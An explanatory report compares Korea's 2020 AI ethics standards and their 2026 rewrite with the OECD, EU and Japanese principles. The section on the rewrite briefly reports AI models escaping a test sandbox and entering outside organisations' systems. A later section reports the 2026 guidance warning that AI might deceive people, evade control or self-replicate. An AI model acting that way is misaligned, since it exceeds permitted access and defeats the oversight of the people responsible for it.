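# Korea's National AI Ethics Standards compared with the OECD, EU and Japanese principles

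## What are Korea's 2020 AI ethics standards, and who wrote them?

Korea's Human-centred AI Ethics Standards, which the South Korean government adopted on 23 December 2020, are a short document on how people should develop and use artificial intelligence. They consist of three basic principles (human dignity, the common good of society, and technology's fitness for purpose) and ten key requirements for putting those principles into practice. They have no legal force. They are also known in English as the National AI Ethics Guidelines. In August 2026 the government replaced these 2020 Standards with the 2026 Principles, a list of three values and seven principles set out in *대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙* (2026) ("Republic of Korea AI Ethics Principles").

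The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT), which runs Korea's technology policy, and the Korea Information Society Development Institute (KISDI), a policy research institute, led the drafting of the 2020 Standards. The similarly named National Information Society Agency worked with the ministry on an earlier set of guidelines in 2018 but did not issue the 2020 Standards.

### Earlier Korean charters and guidelines

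Lists of AI principles were already common by 2020. In *The Threat of AI and Our Response*, Hwang and Park (2020) counted 117 worldwide and separately found seven in Korea. The oldest of the seven was a draft Robot Ethics Charter from the Ministry of Commerce, Industry and Energy, which they date to March 2007. According to Reuters, a task force of 12 scientists, doctors and psychologists was still working on the charter that May, aiming to protect humans from harm and robots from abuse. It never got past the draft stage.

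The next government text came eleven years later, in June 2018, when the National Information Society Agency, MSIT and the Information Culture Forum issued ethical guidelines for what Korean officials then called the "intelligent information society". The guidelines covered AI and other data-driven technologies, and they rested on four principles: publicness, accountability, controllability and transparency. All but controllability have counterparts among the ten key requirements of 2020, and part of controllability is covered by the requirement on safety. In December 2018 the Agency and the Korean Internet Ethics Association issued a second text, on the use of AI in government services.

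In November 2019, KISDI and the Korea Communications Commission, the broadcasting and telecoms regulator, jointly published seven principles for protecting users of AI-based services. KISDI began work with MSIT the following spring.

The direct mandate for the 2020 Standards came from the National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence, which all the ministries announced jointly on 17 December 2019. The law firm Shin & Kim's *Korean Government Announces National AI Strategy to Bolster the Economy* (2019) described it as mostly a plan for economic growth, with 100 action plans under nine strategies. Ethics came in the last of its three parts, where the Republic of Korea's (2020) summary for the World Intellectual Property Organization listed the creation of an "AI ethics system" and a safety net for jobs under the aim of human-centred AI. *Human-Centered National Guidelines for AI Ethics*, an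 entry in the policy database of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), says the strategy called for a code of ethics and a curriculum to teach it.

Some pressure also came from outside the ministries. In September 2020 the National Assembly Research Service, which advises Korea's parliament, urged the government to write comprehensive guidelines because companies and universities were each setting their own. Park, in *Bureaucracy weighs in on AI, gives it a to-do list*, reported that call and described the resulting draft as the first AI ethics standard from the Korean government. This is true only in the narrow sense that the draft was the government's first single text about AI for every field. The government had already endorsed texts on robots, intelligent information technology, public services and self-driving cars.

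### Drafting, from April to December 2020

The main source on how the standards were drafted is the Ministry of Science and ICT's *사람이 중심이 되는 「인공지능(AI) 윤리기준」 마련* (2020), a press release of 23 December 2020 with the full Korean text of the standards attached. In April 2020 the ministry set up a research group of AI ethics specialists. The group analysed the main sets of principles from Korea and abroad, connected them to theoretical work in ethics and philosophy, and wrote a first draft. The ministry then spent three months collecting the views of experts from universities, companies and civic groups. The release does not name the research group's members.

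MSIT and KISDI published the draft on 27 November and held a public hearing on 7 December. Members of the public could also email comments to KISDI until 15 December, according to Jo's *Ministry of Science and ICT Unveils 'Human-Centered' National AI Ethics Guidelines*. On 23 December the two bodies presented the final text at a plenary meeting of the Presidential Committee on the Fourth Industrial Revolution, which coordinated national policy on AI and related technologies. Adoption came only 26 days after the draft was first published and eight days after the deadline for comments.

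The cover of the adopted text says "joint ministries" and names no single author, so library catalogues and policy databases may list it differently. The Australian National University's repository files it as the Joint Ministries' *AI Ethical Standard (2020) (Korean)* (2020), while the OECD entry names MSIT as the responsible body. Both are right, because the ministry and KISDI prepared the text and the government as a whole issued it.

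The November draft was called the "National AI Ethics Standards". The December title dropped "national" and added "human-centred", but the older name remained in use in English.

### Humanity and the three basic principles

The standards' highest value, placed above the three principles, is *inganseong*, which the drafters translated into English as "Humanity". The English word can also mean humankind, but *inganseong* means human nature or humaneness, and the text uses another word, *illyu*, for humankind. According to the preface, AI should be useful to people while preserving and cultivating the character peculiar to human beings, not damaging it. It should do no harm to mind or body, contribute to a good and happy life for individuals, and help reduce social inequality. The slogan for these aims is "AI for Humanity".

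The first basic principle, human dignity, is based on the idea that people are living beings with a body and reason, whose value is not interchangeable with that of any machine, including AI. People may therefore develop and use AI only in ways that do not harm human life or mental and physical health, and AI must be safe and robust enough not to hurt anyone.

The principle of the common good describes society as a community that pursues the well-being and happiness of as many people as possible. Disadvantaged and vulnerable groups, who are easily left behind in an information society, should therefore have access to AI. AI built for the public interest should also raise the general welfare of humankind, which the drafters wanted judged at the social, national and global levels.

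The third principle, *hapmokjeokseong* or fitness for purpose, is the hardest to translate. The adopted wording requires people to develop and use AI ethically and in keeping with its purpose as a tool that human life needs. A second sentence calls for encouraging and promoting AI that serves human life and prosperity.

This principle also changed between November and December. Shin & Kim's *과학기술정보통신부 국가 인공지능 윤리기준 발표* (2020), a note to clients about the draft, summarised it as saying that AI has a purpose and an instrumental value that depend on its user's aims and intentions, and that people should ultimately develop and use it to help humans. The final text does not mention the user's aims. It makes the purpose serving human life, whatever a particular user may want, and also calls for an ethical process. Shin & Kim were paraphrasing, so the exact extent of the rewording is uncertain, but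 the shift from the user's purpose to a human one is substantial.

English summaries have mostly missed this. Jo translates the principle as "purposiveness of technology", and Han, in *Government Establishes 'AI Ethics Guidelines' Outlining AI Development and Utilization Directions*, as "technological purposiveness". Both are literal and hard to understand. Park's "utilization for intended purpose" fits the draft tolerably well but is misleading for the final text, since a surveillance tool that works exactly as its maker intended would pass. The worst version is in kmoonshot.pages.dev's *Origins and Evolution of Korea's AI Ethics Framework*, which calls the principle "technological fairness" and lists "human autonomy" among the ten requirements, though neither is in the Korean text.

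### The ten key requirements

AI must meet the ten key requirements throughout its life cycle for the basic principles to have any effect. The drafters did not assign particular requirements to particular principles, and there is some overlap. For example, access for vulnerable groups comes up under both the common good and diversity.

| Key requirement | Korean term | What people who develop or use AI are to do |
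|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 인권보장 | Respect the rights that all people hold equally, including those in international human rights law, and do not infringe human rights and freedoms |
| Privacy | 프라이버시 보호 | Protect personal privacy at every stage and try to minimise the misuse of personal information |
| Diversity | 다양성 존중 | Reflect the diversity of users; minimise bias by sex, age, disability, region, race, religion or nationality; secure access for vulnerable groups and try to spread the benefits evenly |
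| Prevention of harm | 침해금지 | Never use AI for the purpose of harming people, directly or indirectly, and try to prepare for its risks and bad outcomes |
| Publicness | 공공성 | Use AI for the public good and the common interest of humankind as well as for personal happiness, and educate people about its benefits and dangers |
| Solidarity | 연대성 | Maintain solidarity between social groups, consider future generations, give different parties a fair chance to take part, and work towards international cooperation |
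| Data management | 데이터 관리 | Use data only for its proper purpose, and manage its quality and risks so as to minimise bias |
| Accountability | 책임성 | Designate who is responsible, to limit possible damage, and make clear how responsibility divides among designers and developers, service providers and users |
| Safety | 안전성 | Try to prevent potential dangers, and try to give users a way to control the system when it makes an obvious error or violates someone's rights |
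| Transparency | 투명성 | Try to make AI as transparent and explainable as the situation calls for, and tell people in advance how a product or service uses AI and what the risks are |

Most of these principles are common in other AI ethics lists, but publicness and solidarity are less common. Publicness was already in Korea's 2018 guidelines. It covers the design of AI systems, what society uses them for, and what citizens learn about them. Solidarity covers relations between groups today, care for future generations, and cooperation between countries.

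Of the 22 sentences that make up the ten requirements, 14 are outright obligations or prohibitions, and eight oblige people only to "make efforts". This weaker wording appears in every requirement except human rights, publicness and data management. Safety is the only requirement that uses it throughout, which is odd because safety is an unqualified "must" under the principle of human dignity. Under the transparency requirement, the duty to explain depends on the circumstances and has to take account of conflicts with other principles. The duty to warn people about risks before offering them an AI product has no such condition.

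Few sentences in the standards make clear who has to act. Their subject is usually "the development and use of AI", or they have no subject, which Korean allows. The main exception is the accountability requirement, which calls for someone to decide who is responsible for what.

### A moral norm for everyone

In its release, MSIT describes the 2020 Standards as a moral norm and a norm of self-regulation, rather than a binding law or a binding *jichim*. *Jichim* is the ordinary Korean word for an official guideline or directive, so "Guidelines" is an awkward choice for the common English title of a text that the ministry explicitly distinguished from one.

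The preface explains that the ministries wanted it this way to create conditions for self-regulation, to avoid holding back AI research and industry growth, and to avoid placing an unfair burden on companies that pursue a legitimate profit. Ethics documents rarely state such aims so openly, but they are consistent with the sentence about promotion in the third principle.

The 2020 Standards apply to everyone involved in developing or using AI. The preface lists government and public institutions, developers, suppliers of products and services, and users. The Standards are deliberately general because the ministries wanted a common base on which each sector could build its own more detailed rules. They called the document a "platform" that they would revise as technology and society changed. Checklists for developers, suppliers and users were to follow, along with teaching programmes.

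The drafters acknowledged that principles this broad will conflict, but chose not to rank them. When they do conflict, the preface recommends that the people directly or indirectly affected by the decision seek a compromise through continuing discussion. The standards provide no procedure for this and no body to decide if those people fail to agree.

A short appendix describes AI as a means to human ends, though the drafters added that they were not advocating human selfishness or the supremacy of the human species. They did not assume "strong AI", meaning a system that is sentient, self-aware and really able to think, or treat AI as an independent person. The 2007 task force had set out to protect robots from abuse, but the 2020 text does not treat AI as having interests to protect.

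The weight a company should give such a document was less clear at the time than the ministry's wording suggests. Shin & Kim acknowledged in their note on the draft that compliance would be voluntary. But they also told clients that the government could be seen as having set principles and requirements that AI businesses must observe, and advised clients to start preparing checklists.

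## Where do they agree with the OECD, EU and Japanese principles?

Six of the ten key requirements in the 2020 Standards have a clear counterpart in each of the OECD Principles, the EU Guidelines and Japan's Social Principles, all from 2019. The six are human rights, privacy, diversity, accountability, safety and transparency. Prevention of harm and data management match less closely. Publicness and solidarity correspond only to provisions scattered across each text.

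### The three texts of 2019

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Ministers of the member countries adopted it on 22 May 2019. Its first half consists of five principles:

1. inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being
2. the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy
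3. transparency and explainability
4. robustness, security and safety
5. accountability

These concern everyone with a stake in AI, but most of the duties fall on "AI actors", meaning the people and organisations actively involved in building or running a system. The second half makes five recommendations to governments: invest in research, build up shared data and computing, adapt policy and regulation, prepare workers, and cooperate internationally. The text is not legally binding, but governments that adhere to it make a political commitment that the OECD expects them to do their best to honour.

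The OECD has revised the text twice. In November 2023 it changed the definition of an AI system, partly to make clear that generative AI is included. In May 2024 ministers added passages on misinformation, misuse, and ways to override, repair or safely shut down a system that risks causing undue harm. They also referred explicitly to environmental sustainability and moved traceability and risk management from the safety principle to accountability. The OECD (2024) reported 47 adherents at the time, including the EU, and its overview page still gives that number.

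The EU Guidelines are the work of experts appointed by the European Commission, which set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018. The group had 52 members. It released a draft that December, received 506 comments and published the final text on 8 April 2019, according to Yoo, Chu and Kang (2021), in *유럽(EU)의 인공지능 윤리 정책 현황과 시사점* ("The EU's AI ethics policy and its implications"), a report from Korea's Software Policy & Research Institute. The group started from fundamental rights and set out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability. It then turned these into seven requirements:

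1. human agency and oversight
2. technical robustness and safety
3. privacy and data governance
4. transparency
5. diversity, non-discrimination and fairness
6. societal and environmental well-being
7. accountability

The last chapter of the EU guidelines is an assessment list, which the European Audiovisual Observatory's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019) describes as mainly for developers and deployers. After a five-month pilot, the EU's expert group published a final version in July 2020 with about 140 questions, 15 of them on avoiding bias. When Korea adopted the 2020 Standards five months later, it had only a plan to write checklists.

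A council of 25 people drew up Japan's text. Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo chaired it, and the other members included academics, lawyers, a doctor and executives from Toyota, Hitachi and NEC. A government innovation council adopted the principles on 29 March 2019, and Japan's Cabinet Office (2026) still uses them as the basis for its current AI guideline. The *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* from Japan's Cabinet Office begin with three basic philosophies: dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability. Seven principles follow:

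1. human-centricity
2. education and literacy
3. privacy protection
4. security
5. fair competition
6. fairness, accountability and transparency
7. innovation

The council addressed the Japanese principles to society as a whole, and especially to legislators and government bodies. It left developers and companies to write more specific principles of their own. This explains why so much of the text is about matters that no single company controls, such as school curricula, market dominance and regulatory reform.

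### The ten requirements compared

The table gives the closest provision in each text, using that text's own numbering. The OECD column follows the current wording and marks additions since 2019 with "(2024)", because the Korean drafters could have seen only the 2019 version.

| Korean key requirement | OECD Principles | EU Guidelines | Japan's Social Principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rights | 1.2: respect human rights, the rule of law and democratic values | Requirement 1: foster fundamental rights | Principle 1: do not infringe rights under the constitution and international standards |
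| Privacy | 1.2: privacy and data protection, as items in a list of values | Requirement 3: protect privacy and personal data throughout the life cycle | Principle 3: protect personal data according to its sensitivity and give people a real part in managing it |
| Diversity | 1.1 and 1.2: non-discrimination, fairness, inclusion of under-represented groups | Requirement 5: avoid unfair bias, design for all users | Principle 6: no unjustified discrimination; principle 1: no digital divide |
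| Prevention of harm | Partial. 1.5: manage risks; 1.2: safeguards against misuse (2024) | Ethical principle of prevention of harm; requirement 2: prevent unacceptable harm | Partial. Principle 4: assess and reduce risks; principle 1: do not use AI to manipulate people's decisions |
| Publicness | No single provision. 1.1: benefits for people and planet; 2.4: skills | No single provision. Requirement 6: societal well-being; education as a supporting method | No single provision. Basic philosophy: the public good of humanity; principle 2: education |
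| Solidarity | None on relations between groups. 1.1: reduce inequalities; 2.5: international cooperation | None on relations between groups. Requirement 5: involve stakeholders; requirement 6: future generations | No single provision. Principle 2: avoid divisions between people; section 4.2: international consensus |
| Data management | Partial. 1.5: traceable datasets | Requirement 3: quality, integrity and access | Partial. Principle 3: accuracy of AI that uses personal data; principle 7: collection and upkeep of data |
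| Accountability | 1.5: answer for the system's proper functioning, according to role | Requirement 7: audits, reporting of harm, redress | Principle 6: accountability for results; principle 1: responsibility according to the problem |
| Safety | 1.4: no unreasonable risk in normal use or foreseeable misuse; means to override or shut down (2024) | Requirement 2: resilience and fallback plans; requirement 1: human oversight | Principle 4: balance benefits and risks, research ways to reduce risk |
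| Transparency | 1.3: disclosure, explanation, information for challenging outputs | Requirement 4: traceability, explainability, communication | Principle 6: explanations suited to the case, open dialogue |

The four texts are close on human rights. The Korean drafters referred to international human rights law, and Japan's council referred to the national constitution and international standards.

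All four also cover privacy, but in very different amounts of detail. The OECD's governments only listed it among other values, because their text complements privacy guidelines that the OECD already had. Japan's council explained that AI might call for more care than ordinary data handling because a system can work out someone's politics, finances and tastes from records of their behaviour. The Korean requirement states a general duty without giving reasons.

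Every text rules out unfair discrimination, though the lists of protected characteristics differ. Korea's and Japan's lists both include sex, age, race, religion and nationality. Korea's adds disability and region, and Japan's adds political beliefs. The EU group addressed disability by asking that products be designed so that people can use them whatever their age, gender or abilities.

On safety, Korea's standards were ahead of the OECD's in calling for users to be able to control a system that goes wrong, though only as something to "make efforts" towards. The OECD's 2019 text called for safeguards such as "capacity for human determination", but the OECD did not add an explicit passage on overriding or shutting down a harmful system until 2024. The EU group had already made human oversight part of its first requirement.

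In the Korean text, accountability mostly means deciding in advance who is responsible for what. The EU group went further, calling for audits, protection for whistleblowers, and redress for people whom a system treats unjustly. It also said developers should not go ahead with a system in its current form if they cannot find an ethically acceptable trade-off between conflicting values.

The texts agree only partly on prevention of harm. All three foreign texts address reducing risk, but none has Korea's flat ban on using AI for the purpose of harming people, directly or indirectly. The closest wording is in a different Japanese document, the 2017 ethical guidelines of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, which commit members not to use AI with the intention of harming others, even indirectly. The resemblance is striking, but it does not prove that the Korean drafters took the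 sentence from there.

### What transparency means in practice

A shared heading can still lead to quite different duties. Suppose a bank uses AI to decide on loans and turns someone down.

Under the Korean requirement, a bank has to tell an applicant beforehand how it uses AI and what the risks are. It also has to try to make its system explainable, to a degree that suits the situation and allows for conflicts with other principles. The requirement does not cover what the applicant can do after a refusal.

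Under the OECD principles, a bank should give people harmed by an AI decision the information they need to challenge it. Where feasible and useful, it should also explain in plain language which data, factors and logic led to the result.

The EU group defined transparency more widely, to cover the data, the system and the business model. The bank would have to document how it gathered and labelled its data and which algorithms it used. The applicant could ask for a suitable explanation, since a loan can greatly affect someone's life. If a chatbot handled the application, the bank could not pass it off as human. The EU text covers redress for a wrong decision under accountability rather than transparency.

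Japan's council wanted the bank to explain how it obtains and uses data and how it makes sure the results are appropriate. It also wanted opportunities for open dialogue about the use of AI, where needed, so that people can understand and judge a system's proposals.

Matching headings are therefore only a rough guide to how far the texts agree. A bank that gave a clear notice and made a reasonable attempt at explanation could meet the Korean requirement but not the other three.

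### Two official classifications

Two government bodies have sorted some of these texts before, and their work can be used to check the table. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications compared nine sets of principles on 16 values in *AIガイドライン比較表* ("Comparison table of AI guidelines"). The newest set dates from August 2019, so Korea's is not among them. The OECD, EU and Japanese texts all have entries for 13 of the 16 values, including privacy, fairness, safety, transparency and accountability. The other three are proper use, the quality of training data, and collaboration among AI systems. The ministry found nothing on training data in Japan's Social Principles. This supports treating their match with Korea's data management requirement as partial at best.

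The Japanese table has no row for publicness or solidarity, but its rows for education, inclusion, sustainability and international cooperation cover much of what the Korean drafters put under those two headings. Most of the ideas were therefore already widely shared by 2019, though under different headings.

However, the ministry matched the texts loosely, using the OECD's second principle for four different values: human-centredness, dignity, human intervention and fairness. This makes the texts look more alike than they are, because a broadly worded principle can match many different values. The ten-row table above has some of the same weakness, especially in the rows for publicness and solidarity.

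The second classification comes from the OECD, whose policy database tags the 2020 Standards with four of the five OECD Principles. It leaves out inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being, which is hard to reconcile with the Korean text. Under that principle, AI should benefit people and the planet, include under-represented groups, reduce inequality and help protect the natural environment. Korea's requirements on publicness, solidarity and diversity cover most of these aims, since they include serving the common interest of humankind and future generations and spreading benefits evenly.

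Protecting the natural environment is the only one of the OECD's main aims here that has no Korean counterpart. That might justify a partial match, but not leaving the principle out of the database entry. The entry is also inconsistent, because it lists inclusiveness as the societal challenge that the Korean policy emphasises, with inequality and job insecurity as examples. The missing tag looks like a mistake, so it would be unwise to cite it as evidence that Korea neglected social welfare.

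### Why the texts agree

Korea helped produce the OECD text before it wrote its own. The OECD gave the early work to an informal group of more than 50 experts from governments, companies, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. According to the OECD's list of participants, the group's chair was Wonki Min, a vice-minister at MSIT. Min also chaired the OECD's Committee on Digital Economy Policy, which turned the group's work into a draft Recommendation.

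How much Korea shaped the wording is less certain. In its press release on the 2020 Standards, the Ministry of Science and ICT said Korea had taken a leading part in the OECD text. Vice-Minister Cho more modestly described "an important role" that included the two chairs, at an event that the OECD (2021) summarised. Neither statement identifies a provision that Korea proposed, and a chair can influence a text a lot or hardly at all.

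Korea, as an OECD member, had also agreed in May 2019 to promote and implement the OECD's five principles, so it would have been odd for its own standards to omit transparency or accountability 19 months later. The Korean drafters had started from an analysis of existing principles, which almost guaranteed a good deal of overlap.

The three texts of 2019 were not independent of one another. The EU group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and Japan's council published its own nine days later, while the OECD's experts were still meeting. All three final versions came out within eight weeks of one another. Japan's council cited the EU draft in a footnote on how to define AI, and the OECD database entry *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* says the council aimed to find principles suitable for Japan by "referencing related activities all over the world".

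The agreement among the four texts is therefore weak evidence that different societies reached the same conclusions independently. It does show what these governments and experts were willing to endorse, which matters for cooperation between them.

Korea's guidelines of June 2018 named accountability and transparency three months before the OECD group first met, but they are probably not better evidence, because the Korean agency behind them very probably knew of an earlier Japanese draft. Japan's communications ministry had published draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, and Yoo and colleagues cite a September 2017 publication by the Korean agency as their reference for that draft. Its nine principles included transparency, controllability and accountability, three of the four that Korea chose. The fourth Korean principle, publicness, is not among the Japanese nine.

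## What is particular to the Korean text, and what survived the 2026 rewrite?

Three features of the 2020 Standards have no close match in the OECD Principles, the EU Guidelines or Japan's Social Principles: a promise not to burden companies unfairly, a separate requirement on solidarity, and an appendix on the status of AI. The Korean government dropped all three in the 2026 Principles. It kept the refusal to rank conflicting principles, which is much less unusual. It also filled several gaps, mainly on human intervention and redress, where the 2020 text contained much less than the EU Guidelines.

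### How the government rewrote the standards

MSIT and KISDI began the rewrite in December 2025 under Article 27 of the AI Basic Act. According to Digital Today, a committee of nine advised on the direction, a working group of eight wrote the text, and the experts had met seven times by April 2026. One reason for the rewrite was that ministries and agencies had issued so many guidelines that it was no longer clear how they related to each other. The 2020 Standards were meant to be the common base for such guidelines, but this evidently had not worked very well.

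The first draft, which the ministry announced on 28 May, had three values (human dignity, the common good of society and the trustworthiness of technology) and six principles (human autonomy, privacy, fairness and inclusiveness, sustainability, safety, and transparency). It omitted accountability, although this was one of the ten key requirements of 2020 and all three foreign texts cover it. Choi (2026) reports in *과기정통부, AI 윤리원칙 6년 만에 손질... '국민 우려 해소'에 방점* ("Ministry reworks AI ethics principles after six years") that the ministry added accountability after receiving 116 written comments. The second draft, presented at a public debate on 14 August, also added a principle on reliability and moved sustainability from the principles to the values, where it replaced the trustworthiness of technology.

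The final text is dated 21 August, only a week after the debate. Even so, the public had twelve weeks between the first draft and adoption, compared with 26 days in 2020. Money Today's *Government finalizes AI ethics principles* (2026) reports that 153 opinions were collected in total.

The South Korean government's slides on the new principles cite AI safety incidents as part of the background. In one, several OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In another, after a configuration error, Anthropic models entered outside organisations' systems, mistakenly treating them as practice targets. The companies disclosed these incidents in July 2026, seven months after the rewrite began, so the incidents cannot have prompted it, but they may have influenced the changes made between May and August.

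### Three values, seven principles and separate roles

The 2026 Principles start from human dignity, the common good of society and the sustainability of humanity. They no longer include "humanity" (*inganseong*), which stood above the three basic principles in 2020. Of the 20 sentences in the seven principles, 19 have "AI actors" as their subject.

| Principle of 2026 | What AI actors are to do | Nearest key requirement of 2020 |
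|---|---|---|
| Human-centredness | Use AI to support people's judgement and choices; define its role and try to make human intervention possible when needed; guard against over-reliance | Part of safety |
| Privacy protection | Prevent the use of AI for unjust surveillance; process personal data only as far as a set purpose requires; respect people's control over their own data | Privacy; part of data management |
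| Fairness and inclusiveness | Try to prevent bias that leads to unjust discrimination; try to give everyone access; recognise stakeholders' right to take part in discussions about AI | Diversity; part of solidarity |
| Accountability | Understand and try to carry out their own responsibilities; when something goes wrong, establish who is responsible and see that victims get real redress; bear more responsibility if they have more influence | Accountability |
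| Safety | Design and use AI so that it does not harm life, health or property; match safeguards to the level of risk; prepare for dangers to society and public opinion | Safety; prevention of harm |
| Reliability | Set and maintain a minimum level of performance; try to keep AI within its intended purpose and permitted authority; monitor it in use | None |
| Transparency | Tell stakeholders that AI is in use, how far and with what limits; try to share and understand its criteria and level of risk | Transparency |

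"AI actors" covers everyone from developers to civil society, so the principles alone do not specify who has to do what. The drafters added guidance with a table of roles for each of the 20 sentences: 41 entries for suppliers, 36 for users, and about 50 for government and society. On safeguards, for example, suppliers should keep checking that nobody can easily bypass them, users should not try to bypass them, and government should see that agencies share information after a serious accident. This is far more specific than anything in the 2020 Standards. But the South Korean government told readers not to interpret the guidance as adding new duties, which limits how far anyone can rely on it.

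### Promoting AI and reassuring industry

The 2020 principle of fitness for purpose includes a duty to "encourage and promote" AI that serves human life and prosperity. This is industrial policy, which is odd to find in an ethical principle, but Japan's council had gone further and made innovation a separate principle. The OECD put its advice on investment and innovation in its recommendations to governments, not in its five ethical principles. None of the EU group's seven requirements is about promoting AI.

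The 2020 preface's promise "not to constrain" AI research and industrial growth, or burden companies unfairly, is more unusual. The closest foreign wording is in the OECD's preamble, which calls for a policy environment that "preserves economic incentives to innovate". But that wording is about government policy in general, whereas the Korean promise is about the effect of the ethics document itself.

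The 2026 Principles no longer contain either passage. The preface still begins with what AI can do for productivity and new services, but no principle calls for promoting AI. Perhaps that was no longer necessary, since the full title of the AI Basic Act begins with the development of AI. Officials now give the reassurance to companies in speeches. Money Today's *Draft of AI Ethics Principles Released* quoted a ministry official as saying that no further regulation would be needed if people followed the principles properly.

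### Solidarity and publicness

Much of what the Korean drafters put under these two headings, such as care for future generations and "the common interest of humankind", also appears in the other three texts. But those texts contain nothing like the Ministry of Science and ICT's call for "solidarity in relations between diverse groups", which treats such relations as a distinct thing that AI can damage.

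A social media recommendation system could treat every user alike and still turn groups of users against one another. It would not discriminate against anyone, but it would fall short of the solidarity requirement. Japan's council came closest to this idea when it warned against "disparities or divisions between people", but it was writing about unequal access to education.

In 2026 the drafters split up both requirements. Future generations are now part of the sustainability value. The common interest is now part of the value of the common good, which adds that members of society must judge together what that interest is. Education has become "AI literacy", which is mostly the government's job. The 2020 call for a fair chance to take part is now a right to take part in discussions about how people develop and use AI, though under the guidance this does not entitle everyone to join in developing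 a particular system.

Solidarity between groups has no direct successor. The closest match is under bias prevention, where suppliers should check whether their systems encourage hatred or prejudice. That check would catch the worst cases of the social media example, but it is much narrower than solidarity.

### AI as a means to human ends

The appendix to the 2020 Standards calls AI a "means" for human beings, disclaims "human species-centrism", and sets aside strong AI and AI personhood. The idea of AI as a means was shared. Japan's Cabinet Office also describes AI as a "tool" with which people can show more of their abilities, and the OECD's original definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives". But neither the OECD nor Japan's council took a position on whether AI could be a person or on humans' relation to other species. The EU group mentioned artificial consciousness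 only as a possible long-term concern that many people consider unrealistic.

The appendix, which the 2026 rewrite omits, is therefore the most distinctive part of the 2020 Standards. It is also the least consequential, because it would not require anyone to do anything differently.

The 2026 rewrite also removed the principle of fitness for purpose, apparently in stages. In the May draft, the third value was still about technology, like the third basic principle of 2020, but by August it was about the future of humanity. Part of the old principle remains under reliability, which says AI actors should try to keep AI within its intended purpose. This is narrower, because the old purpose was to serve human life, while the new one is closer to whatever someone designed the system to do. A surveillance tool that works as its maker intended could meet the reliability principle, although it might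 well fail the one on privacy.

The 2026 guidance also describes AI differently, as something people now use for more than following instructions. It warns that as AI becomes more autonomous, it might deliberately deceive people, evade human control, or copy and spread itself regardless of what anyone intends. The 2020 Standards contain no similar warning. None of these dangers depends on AI being sentient, so the drafters could include them without reversing the earlier position on strong AI.

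However, the warning appears only in the guidance on safety, not in the principle itself, and the roles that go with it are quite general. Suppliers should look for risks to society and have ways to prevent, limit and respond to them, but there is no specific advice on how to test for deception or self-replication.

### When principles conflict

The 2020 preface sets no "fixed" order of priority among the principles and leaves the people affected to work out a compromise. The OECD did not rank its principles either. Its governments called them "complementary" and wanted people to consider them as a whole.

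The clearest contrast is with the EU group, which accepted trade-offs but limited them. One of its examples was predictive policing, where forecasting crime may prevent harm but reduce people's autonomy. A summary, *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), quotes the group's rule that certain rights are "absolute and cannot be subject to a balancing exercise", with human dignity as the example. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group Publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* reports that the group also made trade-offs part of its accountability requirement.

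The 2020 Standards list human dignity first but do not require it to prevail over the other items. They also contain some flat prohibitions, such as the one on using AI to harm people, but the preface, read literally, leaves even those open to compromise.

The approach survived the rewrite almost unchanged. The 2026 text again sets no priorities in advance and recommends that those involved look for a balance to suit the situation. If anything, the wording on who should take part is weaker. The 2020 preface referred to stakeholders "directly or indirectly" affected, while the new one refers only to the parties concerned.

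### What the 2020 Standards left out

The 2020 Standards barely address human oversight. They ask only for efforts to let users control a failing system, and don't require anyone to monitor one that seems to be working. The 2026 rewrite made human intervention part of the first principle. It acknowledges that people can no longer follow every decision an AI system makes, but asks suppliers to define what the system does and to provide ways to check, restrict or stop it. When public bodies use AI for important decisions, the government should set standards and procedures for human review. The principle is still soft, because it only asks AI actors to "make efforts" to allow intervention.

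The warning about over-reliance is also new in Korea, though Japan's council had already said in 2019 that society should not become "overly dependent on AI". According to the Korean guidance, people may rely on AI too much partly because a company has designed it to take over their judgement or made its output hard to check.

The lack of any provision for redress was probably the most serious omission. Under the 2026 Principles, AI actors are to see that victims get real redress, this time without the "make efforts" wording. Suppliers should also set up a procedure for requesting it quickly. The rejected loan applicant in the earlier example should now be able to learn the main reasons for the decision and get the information needed to object or ask for a review.

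Some participants in the August debate got more of what they wanted than others. People's Solidarity for Participatory Democracy, a civic group, told the Ministry of Science and ICT that the principles needed stronger provisions on redress and that companies should have independent audits of AI's effects on society. The final text covers redress in some detail but has no provision for such audits. Kakao, a large Korean internet company, urged caution about including training data disclosure because parliament had not yet settled the question. The final guidance still calls on suppliers to give information about the source and use of copyrighted works in training.

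All three foreign texts mention protecting the environment, but none of Korea's 2020 principles or requirements covers it. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the EU group wanted people to treat the environment as a stakeholder throughout an AI system's life. The 2020 Korean preface names it only as one of the fields in which people use AI. In 2026 the Korean drafters made the environment part of the sustainability value and mentioned the strain on resources in the preface. Sustainability had been a principle in the first draft, but between May and August it became a value, which ranks higher. Only the seven principles come with roles, so no particular group has a duty to protect the environment, and no entry in the role tables covers energy use or emissions.

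The 2020 text defined no terms, not even AI. Japan's council also avoided a strict definition of AI, which it thought inappropriate at the time, and applied its principles to "highly complex information systems in general". The 2026 text has seven definitions, two of them from the AI Basic Act. Its definition of the AI life cycle is very close to the OECD's, including the point that the stages need not follow in order. "AI actor" is also an OECD term, but the Korean definition is broader and includes people and organisations only indirectly involved in the process.

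Like the 2020 Standards, the 2026 Principles came without an assessment list, and the drafters again promised a checklist for later.

### Closer to the EU and OECD, with exceptions

The rewrite brings Korea closer to the EU Guidelines on most of these points. The EU group's seven requirements cover human intervention, redress and the environment, and Korea's new reliability principle overlaps with the EU requirement on technical robustness. The EU text is still more demanding because it provides for audits, whistleblower protection and limits on trade-offs.

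The Korean text moved closer to the OECD principles mostly in its vocabulary and in how it divides responsibility. The OECD principles say AI actors should manage risks according to their roles and "their ability to act". Similarly, the Korean standards give more responsibility to those with more AI capability and resources, but they also apply this to countries, which the OECD principles do not.

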